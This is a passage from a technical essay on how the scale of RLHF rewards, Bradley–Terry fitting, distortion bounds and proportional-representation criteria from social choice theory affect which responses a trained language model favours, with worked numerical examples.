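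The ranking guarantees that C becomes more likely and A less likely, but it doesn't determine by how much, or whether B becomes more or less likely.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) distinguishes utilities that rank responses identically from utilities that lead to the same policies. Utilities with the same ranking can lead to different policies, but the paper gives two exceptions. The first is training without a penalty, where the model always gives the top response, so only the order matters. The second is a linear reward with sufficiently varied responses. Two weight vectors that order all the responses identically must then be positive multiples of each other, and multiplying a reward by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by it.

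Changing β can therefore make rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for A, B and C give the same results as 0, 1 and 2, but not the same results as 0, 1 and 10. With 0, 1 and 2, training multiplies B's odds against A and C's odds against B by the same factor, e^β. With 0, 1 and 10, the factors are e^β and e^(9β).

Aouad and colleagues add that if the starting model already orders the responses as the reward does, the trained model will too. In the table, the starting model orders them the opposite way, and the three trained models rank the responses by probability as ABC, BCA and CBA.

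A developer can avoid the problem with best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With four samples from the starting model, this selects C 34% of the time, B 53% and A 13% under all three rewards.

### Differences in scale between prompts

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, but multiplying those rewards by 10 has the same effect as making β ten times as large for that prompt alone. A reward model with larger reward gaps on medical questions than on poems therefore trains the model harder on medicine, even if no one intended that.

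Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare a model that corrects a dangerous medical error with one that slightly improves two other answers. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but they value the medical correction at 100 and the other improvements at 0.2 each, so the first model is better overall. They prove that no algorithm using only comparisons of responses to the same prompt can always find the best model among those available.

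Such trade-offs arise in practice because one set of parameters has to handle every prompt. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model directly on comparisons, the average loss fell, but 27% of the 100 validation examples they tracked ended with a higher loss than they started with.

Some training methods change the scale again. The original form of GRPO, a widely used algorithm, divides rewards by their standard deviation among the responses sampled for the same prompt. This removes differences in scale between prompts, including any that reflected importance, but preserves the relative sizes of gaps within a prompt.

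### The reward's shape and the penalty's shape

We can't judge whether the gaps within a prompt are the right size without knowing which penalty the developer will use. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) studies the reversed penalty, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which averages over the starting model's responses instead of the trained model's. With β = 1, the best policy becomes

π(y) = π₀(y) / (c − r(y)),

where c is a constant larger than every reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. For rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the probability of C is 48%, compared with 34% under the usual penalty.

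The usual penalty would give the same 48% if we replaced each reward r with −log(c − r). This function is strictly increasing, so it preserves the ranking, but it curves upwards, so it stretches the gaps near the top. Here the two gaps of 1 become about 0.6 and 1.8. Changing the penalty can therefore have exactly the same effect as transforming the rewards in a way that doesn't affect whether they satisfy any ordinal axiom.

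### What sets the scale in a Bradley–Terry fit

If an unrestricted fit reproduces the win rates, the gap between two rewards is the log-odds of the win rate. If the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses, a model trained with β = 1 produces each one as often as people prefer it. With β = 10, a 60% majority gets its preferred response 98% of the time.

The gap therefore measures how many people prefer a response, not how strongly. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerously wrong medical advice, two improvements that nearly everyone would choose. Both win rates are close to 100%, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the improvements as equally large.

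On a unanimous pair, the fit pushes the gap towards infinity unless something stops it, such as the small penalty on large rewards mentioned earlier. If the gap is d and we add a penalty of kd² to the average loss, then at the minimum

1/(1 + e^d) = 2kd.

| Penalty k | Fitted gap | Factor by which training multiplies the odds (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 4.7 | 106 |
| 0.0001 | 6.6 | 750 |

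Every reward in the table orders the pair correctly, so all of them satisfy Pareto efficiency. The axiom applies to exactly those pairs where the labels determine the order but don't limit the gap. Pairs with a single label have the same problem, so for most training data the gaps depend on regularisation, when training stops and what the model has learned from other pairs.

### How the fit treats strong preferences

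Aouad and colleagues derived how a linear Bradley–Terry fit weighs annotators with different strengths of preference. Suppose the differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and let vᵢ be annotator i's weights. The fitted weights then point in the direction of

average of h(vᵢ)vᵢ, where h(v) = average of σ(v·x)(1 − σ(v·x)) over the compared differences x.

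The factor σ(1 − σ) is largest when an annotator is undecided and close to zero when their choice is nearly certain, so h is smaller for annotators with strong preferences.

People with extremely strong preferences still influence the fit, but beyond a certain point, having even stronger preferences adds almost nothing to their influence. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the fit ignores these people, but their formula doesn't support this. In the formula, h falls only in inverse proportion to the length of v, so the product h(v)v approaches a fixed length instead of zero. If the features are independent with variance 1, someone with weights of length 10 has about 1.9 times the influence of someone with weights of length 1.

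Their proposed alternative, the sign estimator, chooses the reward that agrees with as many recorded choices as possible. In the earlier notation, with unlimited data, it maximises

average of (2w(a, b) − 1) · sign(r(a) − r(b)) over compared pairs.

For an unrestricted reward and equally frequent pairs, this is the same as minimising Kemeny's total disagreement, so the method satisfies Pareto efficiency and both majority axioms. Aouad and colleagues don't draw this connection, but they prove that the estimator recovers the order of average utility when people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around that average. Under that symmetry, one option's win rate against another is above one half exactly when its average utility is higher.

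Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. A language model answered for each person, based on a summary of that person's survey responses, and the researchers fitted utilities to its answers. The sign estimator ordered 8.2% of pairs differently from average utility, compared with 11.6% for the standard fit. This is encouraging, since the simulated population was not designed to be symmetric, but both figures depend on how well the language model imitates people.

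The sign estimator doesn't learn the scale, since any strictly increasing transformation of the reward achieves the same score. For linear rewards, Aouad and colleagues fix the length of the weights at 1, which leaves only β to choose. With an unrestricted reward, someone would have to choose every gap between reward values.

### Evidence from training language models

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the size of reward differences matters. They used an existing reward model as the true reward, then made a copy that ranked every response identically but gave the responses rewards that were closer together. They also trained five ordinary reward models on different mixtures of data. These models correctly ordered between 59% and 66% of pairs of the starting model's own responses. All the rewards were on a common scale, so the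 copy differed from the true reward in the relative sizes of its gaps, not just in its units.

The copy improved the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Razin and colleagues attribute this to low reward variance, which is the variance of the rewards across responses that the language model is likely to give. The policy formula shows the connection. If we increase β slightly, the average reward rises at the rate

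d(average reward)/dβ = variance of r under the current policy.

In the example with A, B and C, the three rewards give the same rankings, but their variances at the start are 0.0045, 0.45 and 8.6. Razin and colleagues prove that, as the variance shrinks, the time gradient training needs for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. A reward can rank every response correctly and still have a variance arbitrarily close to zero.

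Across the rewards in this experiment, the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the starting model's responses. The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only a few rewards and one was the perfectly accurate copy with deliberately small gaps. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

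High variance does not make up for a bad ranking either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own reward but, because it was inaccurate, not in the true reward. For best-of-N sampling, by contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal, whatever the size of its reward differences.

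Other studies compare reward models of similar accuracy. These comparisons are weaker evidence about scale, because two models can each be right 75% of the time but make their mistakes on different pairs.

- *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy, with varying results from models of similar accuracy.
- *R-Align* (2026) used two reward models with comparable benchmark scores. The policy trained with one of them collapsed in performance even as its reward kept rising.
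- *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared three reward models that did about equally well in best-of-N sampling. Two of them quickly led to worse responses when used for reinforcement learning. The gaps may be responsible, but reinforcement learning also takes a model to responses that best-of-N sampling would rarely find.

Even a wrong ranking can sometimes help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies how probability moves during training. In its simplest case, the score that determines a response's probability changes at the rate π(y)(r(y) − average reward), where π(y) is the response's current probability and r(y) is its reward. The score of a likely response with a mediocre reward can therefore rise faster than that of an unlikely response with a high reward. Suppose responses A, B and C have starting probabilities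 of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and true rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2. B's score rises at a rate of 0.26 and C's at 0.14. If we wrongly give B a reward of 0, C's rate increases to 0.18 and B's score falls.

Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall around a mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time, so a reward that wrongly ties two responses, A and B, can speed up progress towards the best one. If everyone prefers B to A, that tie violates Pareto efficiency. A violation on one pair therefore does not prove that a reward will train a worse model. When they adjusted ranking accuracy for how harmful each error was, it usually predicted training results better, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

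### Real training stops before the optimum

The policy formula describes the end of training, which real models may never reach. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a penalty that corresponds to β = 200. At the optimum, a reward gap of 0.1 standard deviations would multiply the odds by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, so the model would almost always give the response with the highest reward, and the size of the gaps would hardly matter. But when Wang and colleagues varied the penalty, the change in the model's behaviour levelled off at about half of what the formula implies, and the initial change didn't depend on β.

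They predicted behaviour from a covariance instead. If f is a feature of a response, such as its number of headings, and Δr is the change a developer makes to the reward, then

change in average f ≈ κ · covariance of f and Δr among responses to the same prompt,

where κ depends on how long training lasts. We can apply this to the earlier example by letting f be 1 for response B and 0 otherwise. The covariance is 0.015 for rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.15 for 0, 1 and 2, but −0.09 for 0, 1 and 10. B therefore starts to lose probability immediately in the last case, although its place in the ranking is the same.

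Wang and colleagues fixed their predictions before doing 54 training runs. The covariance explained 82% of the change in the features they studied after 200 steps, although they left out two of the eight edited rewards because responses became extremely long. They did not test a prediction based on rankings alone, so their results support using the sizes of reward differences but do not show how much the sizes improve prediction.

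### Can we compare how strongly two people feel?

If the size of reward differences matters, how much people care seems a natural basis for it. Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected over 25,000 answers. The annotators reported that this took about 6–10% longer than choosing between the responses. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices, though some of this advantage may come from being trained on data in the same units.

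Money amounts let us compare the strength of one person's preferences across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem requires only this, because they consider only the developer's preferences. Comparing different people is harder because their wealth affects how much they can offer. In the college admissions example, wealthy customers could offer more to remove a mention of the Pell Grant than students could offer to keep it. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes differences in wealth but also any real difference in how much people care overall.

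The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, so such comparisons are value judgements and not science. Arrow took a similar position when he developed his theorem. Choices between gambles don't make satisfaction comparable across people, because they don't fix each person's unit of utility.

The order of responses by average utility can change with the unit used for each annotator's utilities. For the five annotators who ranked A, B, C and D, the order was ADBC with the utilities given earlier. If we rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 for their least favourite response to 1 for their favourite, the order becomes BACD, although nobody's preferences have changed, even over gambles.

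An ordinalist can accept that training needs numbers but deny that the numbers must represent strength of preference. The gap between two Bradley–Terry rewards, for instance, can measure how the votes split. Best-of-N sampling avoids the issue because it uses only the order of the rewards, and maximal lotteries avoid it because they use only majority margins.

John Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 to defend adding up people's utilities. Suppose that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. Aouad and colleagues justify average utility as the goal of RLHF with a version of the theorem that also treats people symmetrically.

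The theorem alone doesn't answer Robbins's objection, because equal weights mean nothing until we choose a unit for each person's utility. Harsanyi also replied that we compare people's satisfaction all the time by imagining ourselves in their position, with their tastes as well as their circumstances. He thought this was reasonable because people share a similar psychology, and their differences have causes we can investigate. Sen raised a different objection, that a utility representing someone's choices between gambles may not measure their well-being, so a weighted sum of such utilities need not be utilitarian in the usual sense.

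Sen also argued that people's gains and losses can be compared inexactly. His example was Nero, who supposedly played music while Rome burned. We can be confident that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained without knowing exactly how to weigh his pleasure against their suffering. Sen called this partial comparability and proposed accepting a social judgement only if it holds for every plausible choice of units.

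To apply his idea to the five annotators, we rescale their utilities to run from 0 to 1 and allow one person's unit to be worth up to k times another's. One response is then definitely better than another if its supporters' total gain is more than k times its opponents' total loss.

| Largest allowed ratio between units | What we can conclude | Rankings left, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all equal) | The order is BACD | 1 |
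| 1.3 | B is first and D is last | 2 |
| 2 | D is last | 6 |
| 3 | A and B are better than D | 8 |
| No limit | A is better than D | 12 |

If there is no limit on how much stronger one person's preferences can be than another's, a single opponent's loss could outweigh everyone else's gains, so the only settled comparison is A over D, which is unanimous. That leaves the same 12 rankings that Pareto efficiency allows. Ruling out more rankings requires only a rough limit on how much people's strengths of preference can differ, but that limit has to come from a separate judgement about people, because their rankings don't show how strong their preferences are.

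## Distortion, or how much average welfare a method can lose

Suppose the goal is to maximize average utility, even though it is hard to compare how strongly two people feel. Annotators' comparisons don't determine which response has the highest average, but they may still let us pick one that is never much worse. Distortion measures how much worse it could be. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the concept for voting rules in 2006, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applied it to the methods used to train language models.

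Let U(a) be the average utility of response a in the population, and U(π) the average utility of a policy π. The distortion of π on a given set of comparisons is

the largest possible value of U(best response) / U(π),

where we consider every set of utilities that fits the comparisons. A method's distortion is the largest value it reaches on any comparisons. If it is 1, the method always finds the best response, and if it is 3, people may get only a third of the best achievable average. Like Halpern and colleagues, we consider one prompt at a time.

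A ratio of utilities is meaningful only if the scale has a fixed zero. One common setting puts every utility between 0 and 1. The other replaces utility with the distance between a response and a person's own position, and each person prefers closer responses.

### When people always choose what they prefer

Suppose 51% of people value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while the other 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. A is the Condorcet winner, and neither option is unanimously preferred, so a method that chooses A satisfies all three axioms. But A's average utility is 0.0051 and B's is 0.49, about 96 times as much. If the majority valued A at 0.0001 instead, the ratio would be about 9,600, although nobody's ranking would change.

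We can limit the ratio by rescaling each person's utilities to add up to 1. Anyone who prefers A then gives it at least ½, so if at least half the people prefer A, A's average utility is at least ¼. The two averages add up to 1, so B's is at most ¾ and the ratio is at most 3. With a 51% majority for A, the ratio approaches its limit of 2.92 when the majority is almost indifferent and the minority cares only about B.

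This protection fails with four responses. Suppose three equal groups each have a different favourite, and everyone ranks the fourth response, a compromise, second. The compromise beats each favourite two to one, so it is the Condorcet winner, and it also has the highest Borda count. If people care almost entirely about their favourites, each favourite has an average utility of about one third and the compromise has almost none.

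Gölz and colleagues note that the Borda count and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion in this setting. Among rules that pick a single response, plurality has the lowest distortion, of order m² for m responses. Its winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the people, each of whom values it at 1/m or more, so its average value is at least 1/m². Gölz and colleagues see it as a fault of the classical framework that plurality comes out best, since few social choice theorists would recommend it.

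### Hesitation carries information

Their alternative is to assume that each person makes mistakes as in the Bradley–Terry model, so that person i chooses a over b with probability

σ(γ(uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b))),

where all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and a larger γ means fewer mistakes. (Gölz and colleagues write β for this parameter and call it a temperature, but β already stands for the strength of training here.) With γ = 4.6, a person chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of cases.

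In the example above, the 51% who barely care would then choose A only slightly more than half the time, while the 49% would almost always choose B. A would win only 27% of the choices, so B would be the Condorcet winner, which under this model means the response that wins most of the choices against each rival, even if most people slightly prefer another. If we instead asked everyone many times and kept only each person's usual answer, A would win with 51% again, so cleaner data can be worse for average utility.

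### The loss no method can avoid

Because σ flattens as the gap grows, many weak preferences can cancel a few much stronger ones.

Suppose γ is 4.6, and 18.7% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 81.3% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Choices between any two responses then split evenly. If each person makes only one choice, the data look like coin flips, so no method can tell which response is A. When there are many responses, a method will almost always pick one other than A. That response has an average utility of 0.081, while A's is 0.187, or 2.3 times as high.

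As the majority's 0.1 shrinks towards zero, the ratio approaches

K = (γ/2) · (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ)).

K is the slope of the choice curve at zero divided by its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below K for every number of responses.

When people make several comparisons each, a method might identify A from patterns in their answers. But the bound still applies to any method that follows the seemingly sensible rule of giving a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m. After a small change to the example, A loses to every other response but still has the highest average utility, so this rule prevents a method from doing better than K.

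### Why maximal lotteries reach the limit

A maximal lottery is a distribution that no other distribution beats by expected majority margin. Its worst-case distortion is exactly K. This is the strongest argument for Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards such a lottery.

The proof needs one inequality. If a person values a at u and b at v, then

σ(γ(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (γ/4)u − kv, where k = σ(γ) − ½.

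When u is at least v, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope γ/4, and k is at most γ/4. When u is less than v, the curve lies below the straight line between gaps of −1 and 0, which has slope k.

Now let b be the response with the highest average utility and draw a from the maximal lottery π. The lottery doesn't lose to b on average, so the left side averages at least zero. Averaging the right side gives

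0 ≤ (γ/4)U(π) − kU(b), and therefore U(b)/U(π) ≤ (γ/4)/k = K.

This proof uses only the fact that π doesn't lose to the best response. A Condorcet winner doesn't lose to any response, so its average utility is also within a factor of K of the best. Whenever there is a Condorcet winner, Condorcet consistency alone gives the best guarantee available from one comparison per person.

### Reward learning without a penalty

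Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF always gives the response with the highest Borda count. This response may lose to the best one in a direct comparison, so we can't apply the inequality to that pair. Gölz and colleagues instead apply it twice, comparing each of the two with a typical response in the data. The Borda winner wins at least half its comparisons, so a typical response is at most K times as good as the winner. The best response's Borda count is no higher than the winner's, and comparing the best response with a typical one adds a second factor of K.

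| Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | γ | Maximal lottery, worst case (K) | RLHF without a penalty, upper bound (K²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The true worst case for RLHF lies between the last two columns. Gölz and colleagues prove that it is above K whenever there are at least three responses, and that for large γ it is at least about γ, which is twice the optimum.

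The gap appears in an example with γ = 4.6, one response P, one response Q, and a hundred interchangeable responses of type R.

| Share of people | Utility of P | Utility of Q | Utility of each R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16% | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 12% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.072 | 0.216 | 0.160 |

Q wins 55% of the choices against P and 50.1% against each R, so it is the Condorcet winner. It also has the highest average utility. But P wins 50.3% against each R, and with a hundred Rs in the data, this small advantage gives P the highest Borda count. RLHF therefore chooses P, whose average utility is a third of Q's. The margins are so small that only an enormous dataset would produce this error reliably, though a smaller one could produce it by chance.

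### What the penalty changes

Gölz and colleagues also study RLHF with a limit on the KL divergence from the starting model, which they show is equivalent to the usual penalty. They compare each method with the best policy within the same limit, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially in γ.

Their construction has three responses. With γ = 4.6, we could use these utilities:

| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
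|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

Suppose C is by far the best response, but the starting model almost never gives it and gives A and B equally often. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. B wins 3.94% of its comparisons with C, and A wins 3.90%, so the fit gives B a slightly higher reward than A. The limit prevents the model from learning to give C, so training moves it towards B. But A has 6.5 times B's average utility and would win 69% of direct comparisons with it. With γ = 10, a similar example loses a factor of about 640 in average utility.

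This is an extreme case. C's reward is so much higher than the others' that training would favour C unless its starting probability were tiny. But C must also appear in most of the comparisons, so they can't come from the starting model.

How pairs are sampled matters even more if the two responses aren't drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then be unlimited for any γ. They raise this as a concern about Chatbot Arena because it shows new and highly ranked models more often. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes.

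Maximal lotteries keep their guarantee of K under the limit, however the pairs are sampled, if we restrict both players in the underlying game to policies within the limit. The best permitted policy is then one of the possible opponents, so the same proof applies. In the example, the lottery would favour A because A beats B directly. But a developer can't use this guarantee to decide how far to move from the starting model. Under a limit of zero, the starting model has a distortion of 1 because it is the only policy allowed.

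Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when the compared responses come from the starting model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, has since analysed a version of RLHF that clips the fitted rewards before training. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) report in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that this version's distortion grows at most linearly in γ, for γ of at least 1, if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the starting model. The optimal distortion also grows linearly, although its constant may be smaller. In the example with A, B and C, this sampling would make A against B the most common comparison between different responses, and the fit would rank A higher. RLHF's exponential distortion therefore depends on comparing responses that the starting model would rarely produce, or on leaving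 the rewards unclipped.

### Utilities as distances

In the metric setting, people and responses are points in a space, and each person prefers whichever response is closer. The distances must satisfy the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Distortion is now the largest possible value of the average distance to the chosen response divided by the lowest achievable average distance.

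Here a Condorcet winner has a distortion of at most 3, even if people never make mistakes and so reveal nothing about how much they care. Let c be the Condorcet winner, b the response with the lowest average distance, and D the distance between them. A share p of people, at least half, are closer to c than to b. For each of them,

D ≤ distance to b + distance to c ≤ 2 × distance to b,

so they are at least D/2 from b, and the average distance to b is at least pD/2. Choosing c instead of b costs these people nothing, and it costs each of the others at most D. The average distance to c is therefore at most (1 − p)D higher than the average distance to b. Dividing by the average distance to b gives

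distortion ≤ 1 + (1 − p)D / (pD/2) = 2/p − 1.

This bound is 3 when p is one half, and falls to 1.67 when three quarters of people prefer c to b. The bound is tight. If 51% of people are almost halfway between the two responses and 49% are exactly at b, the ratio is about 2.92. No method that must pick a single response can guarantee less than 3, because when people split evenly between two responses, either one could be the worse choice in a case like this.

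The Borda count gives no such protection. Suppose there are ten responses, and 89% of people are at b and rank b first and x second. The other 11% are halfway between b and the remaining nine responses but lean slightly away from b, so they rank x first and b last. With 9 points for first place and 0 for last, 100 people would give x 811 points and b 801. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit would therefore rank x first, although 89% of people prefer b and the average distance to x is 17 times the average distance to b. With more responses, an even smaller minority can have this effect.

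Gölz and colleagues object that the metric setting rules out many ordinary preferences. In that setting, if one person likes both x and y, the two responses must be close together, so anyone else who likes x must also like y. But one person may like both a blunt two-line answer and a long, gentle one, while another likes only the blunt one.

### What the axioms guarantee

Pareto efficiency and anonymity barely limit distortion. When people make mistakes as in the Bradley–Terry model, every win rate is strictly between 0 and 1, so with unlimited data annotators are never unanimous about any pair. Even a method that always picks the response with the lowest Borda count would satisfy both axioms, and that response could be worthless to everyone. In the metric setting, suppose 99 people are at b and one is at c. Choosing c is Pareto efficient because one person prefers it, but people's average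 distance from c is 99 times their average distance from b.

The table gives the worst-case distortion for methods that satisfy these two axioms, for a Condorcet winner, and for the Borda winner, which an unrestricted fit ranks first.

| Setting | Pareto efficiency and anonymity only | A Condorcet winner | The Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities from 0 to 1, no mistakes | No limit | No limit | No limit |
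| The same, but each person's utilities add up to 1 | No limit | No limit with four responses | No limit with four responses |
| Utilities from 0 to 1, mistakes with γ = 4.6 | No limit | At most 2.34 | Between 2.34 and 5.50 |
| Distances, no mistakes | No limit | At most 3 | Grows with the number of responses |

Condorcet consistency therefore constrains average welfare only when something links the votes to the strength of people's preferences. In the third row that link is mistakes, and in the fourth it is the triangle inequality. A developer who doubts that either link holds can't rely on any of the three axioms to guarantee welfare.

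### Is the worst case informative?

A method with a high worst-case loss might do well on ordinary data. Brodkey and colleagues tested this using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities. They simulated one comparison per person with no mistakes apart from random tie-breaking, so the theory gave no finite bound. They measured distortion in each of six overlapping groups, including the whole population. For a maximal lottery, distortion averaged 1.28 in the worst-off group, so it averaged at most that in the whole population.

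However, this was an easy test, because serving the coffees at random gave a worst-group average of only 1.12. The researchers also kept every policy fairly close to random. In a second study, a language model generated ratings of six answers to why the sky is blue, two of which were wrong. In the worst-off group, random answers averaged 1.74 and the maximal lottery averaged 1.36. Both results are far from the theoretical extremes, but neither study used real people's preferences over a language model's responses.

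Brodkey and colleagues also prove a bound that improves when people agree. Let R be the average utility if everyone got their own favourite, minus the average utility of the best single response. A maximal lottery has an average utility at most (K − 1)R below that of the best single response. Suppose the best single response averages 0.8 and personal favourites would average 0.9. With γ = 4.6, the lottery averages at least 0.67, so its distortion is at most 1.2 instead of 2.34.

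The worst case is still useful for comparing methods, since a developer rarely knows in advance how the population's utilities are distributed. It is less useful for predicting how much welfare a particular model will lose.

### Whose utility, and on what scale?

Distortion also assumes that we can add different people's utilities. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, justify weighted sums with Harsanyi's theorem, but as we saw, the theorem doesn't determine the units of each person's utility. Gölz and colleagues effectively set these units by assuming the same γ for everyone, which implies that two people who choose between a pair of options equally consistently care equally about the difference.

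This assumption can fail badly. Suppose 90% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, but answer so carelessly that they choose A only 51% of the time. The other 10% have the opposite preference and choose B 99% of the time. A then wins 46% of the choices, so a maximal lottery picks B, although A's average utility is nine times as high. This ratio is far above the supposed limit of 2.34. A developer could use test questions with obvious answers to help identify careless annotators, then estimate a separate γ for each person.

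Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a diverse population, and ask whether their approach could be extended to fairness.

The choice of scale can change the result even when everyone answers carefully. In the example with 51% and 49%, adding 1 to every utility leaves everyone's preferences and their strength unchanged but lowers the ratio from 96 to about 1.5. Rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, as we did for the five annotators, makes A the better response, by 0.51 to 0.49.

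Gölz and colleagues can reply that they require only that utilities lie between 0 and 1. This is a weaker condition than the usual ways of rescaling impose, so their upper bounds also cover utilities that add up to 1 or run from exactly 0 to 1. But the bounds carry over only if people's choices follow the rescaled utilities with a common γ. If rescaling turns someone's utility gap of 0.01 into a gap of 1, their γ has to fall from 4.6 to 0.046 to explain the same choices.

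If we measure the loss as a difference instead of a ratio, it doesn't depend on where zero lies. Choosing A over B in the example lowers average utility by 0.485, whether or not we add 1 to every utility. The bound for maximal lotteries also limits this difference. With utilities between 0 and 1 and γ = 4.6, the lottery's average utility is at most 0.57 below the highest possible average.

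## Proportional representation of disagreeing groups

Average utility can be high even when the same people lose every time. Suppose two groups, with 60% and 40% of the annotators, rank the responses to every prompt in opposite orders. A reward that follows the larger group's ranking on every prompt satisfies all three axioms and pairwise majority consistency. The groups disagree on every pair of responses, so Pareto efficiency imposes no constraint. The larger group's favourite is always the Condorcet winner, and its ranking is the majority ranking.

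The majority axioms require this outcome. If the reward scored the 40%'s preferred response higher on even one prompt, it would violate both axioms on that prompt.

### Sharing influence within a prompt and across prompts

If a prompt has two responses and the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak, the trained model gives only the response that one group prefers. A stronger penalty can produce a 60/40 split, as we saw, but the minority's share then depends on a training setting that nobody chose with representation in mind.

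A single reward can still share influence between groups of 60% and 40% by siding with the larger group on 60 of every 100 prompts and with the smaller group on the other 40. If each person gains 1 unit of utility whenever the model takes their side, average utility per prompt is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.60 if the model always sides with the larger group.

Sharing decisions can also raise the average gain if the groups care about different prompts. Suppose each person can gain 1 unit in total from ten prompts. The larger group cares about all ten equally, and the smaller group cares about only four. If the smaller group decides those four, its members gain 1 unit each and the larger group's members gain 0.6 each, for an average of 0.76. Majority rule on all ten gives an average of 0.60. But a developer can't identify the four prompts from comparisons alone.

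### Justified representation

Committee voting theory defines how much representation a group deserves when several candidates are chosen. Suppose n people each approve some responses, and we choose k responses. Justified representation, which Haris Aziz and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires that if at least n/k people all approve the same response, at least one of those people approves a chosen response. Extended justified representation covers larger groups by requiring that if at least ℓn/k people all approve the same ℓ responses, at least one of those people approves at least ℓ of the chosen responses.

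If we choose one response, the test applies only when everyone approves the same one, so it requires nothing in the 60/40 case. If we choose two, both could suit the larger group, because the threshold is half and the smaller group is only 40%. With three, the threshold falls to a third, so the choice must include something the 40% approve. With five, the extended test requires three responses that the larger group approves and two that the smaller group approves, provided each group approves enough responses and they approve none in common.

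The k places could be alternative answers shown to a user. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a closely related condition while a model is answering, and observes that most work on social choice for alignment combines preferences before deployment. The places could also be reward functions. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to represent n rankings by k rankings. Its pairwise condition requires at least t of the k rankings to put a above b if at least tn/k people prefer a to b. With five rankings, if 60% of people prefer a to b and 40% prefer b to a, three rankings must put a above b and two must put b above a. A group of 10% has no guarantee with fewer than ten rankings.

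With k = 1, this condition is the same as Pareto efficiency. A ranking that reverses a unanimous pair therefore fails the paper's definition, although the paper calls this case trivial and claims that any ranking satisfies it unless all the inputs are identical. For all k ≥ 2 and n ≥ k + 2, there is a profile that no k rankings can represent in this way. Single-peaked preferences rule out such profiles.

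### The proportional veto

A single reward can protect a minority if some response is a compromise. Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981 that groups should be able to veto responses in proportion to their size. As Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, define it, a group T can veto response a if

|N_a(T)| / m < |T| / n,

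where N_a(T) contains a and every response that at least one member of T ranks below a. Moulin proved that at least one response always survives. The survivors form the proportional veto core.

In the 60/40 case with two responses, the smaller group cannot veto either. If there are five responses, and the larger group ranks them ABCDE and the smaller group ranks them EDCBA, the smaller group can veto A and the larger group can veto D and E. The core is therefore {B, C}, which excludes A, the Condorcet winner.

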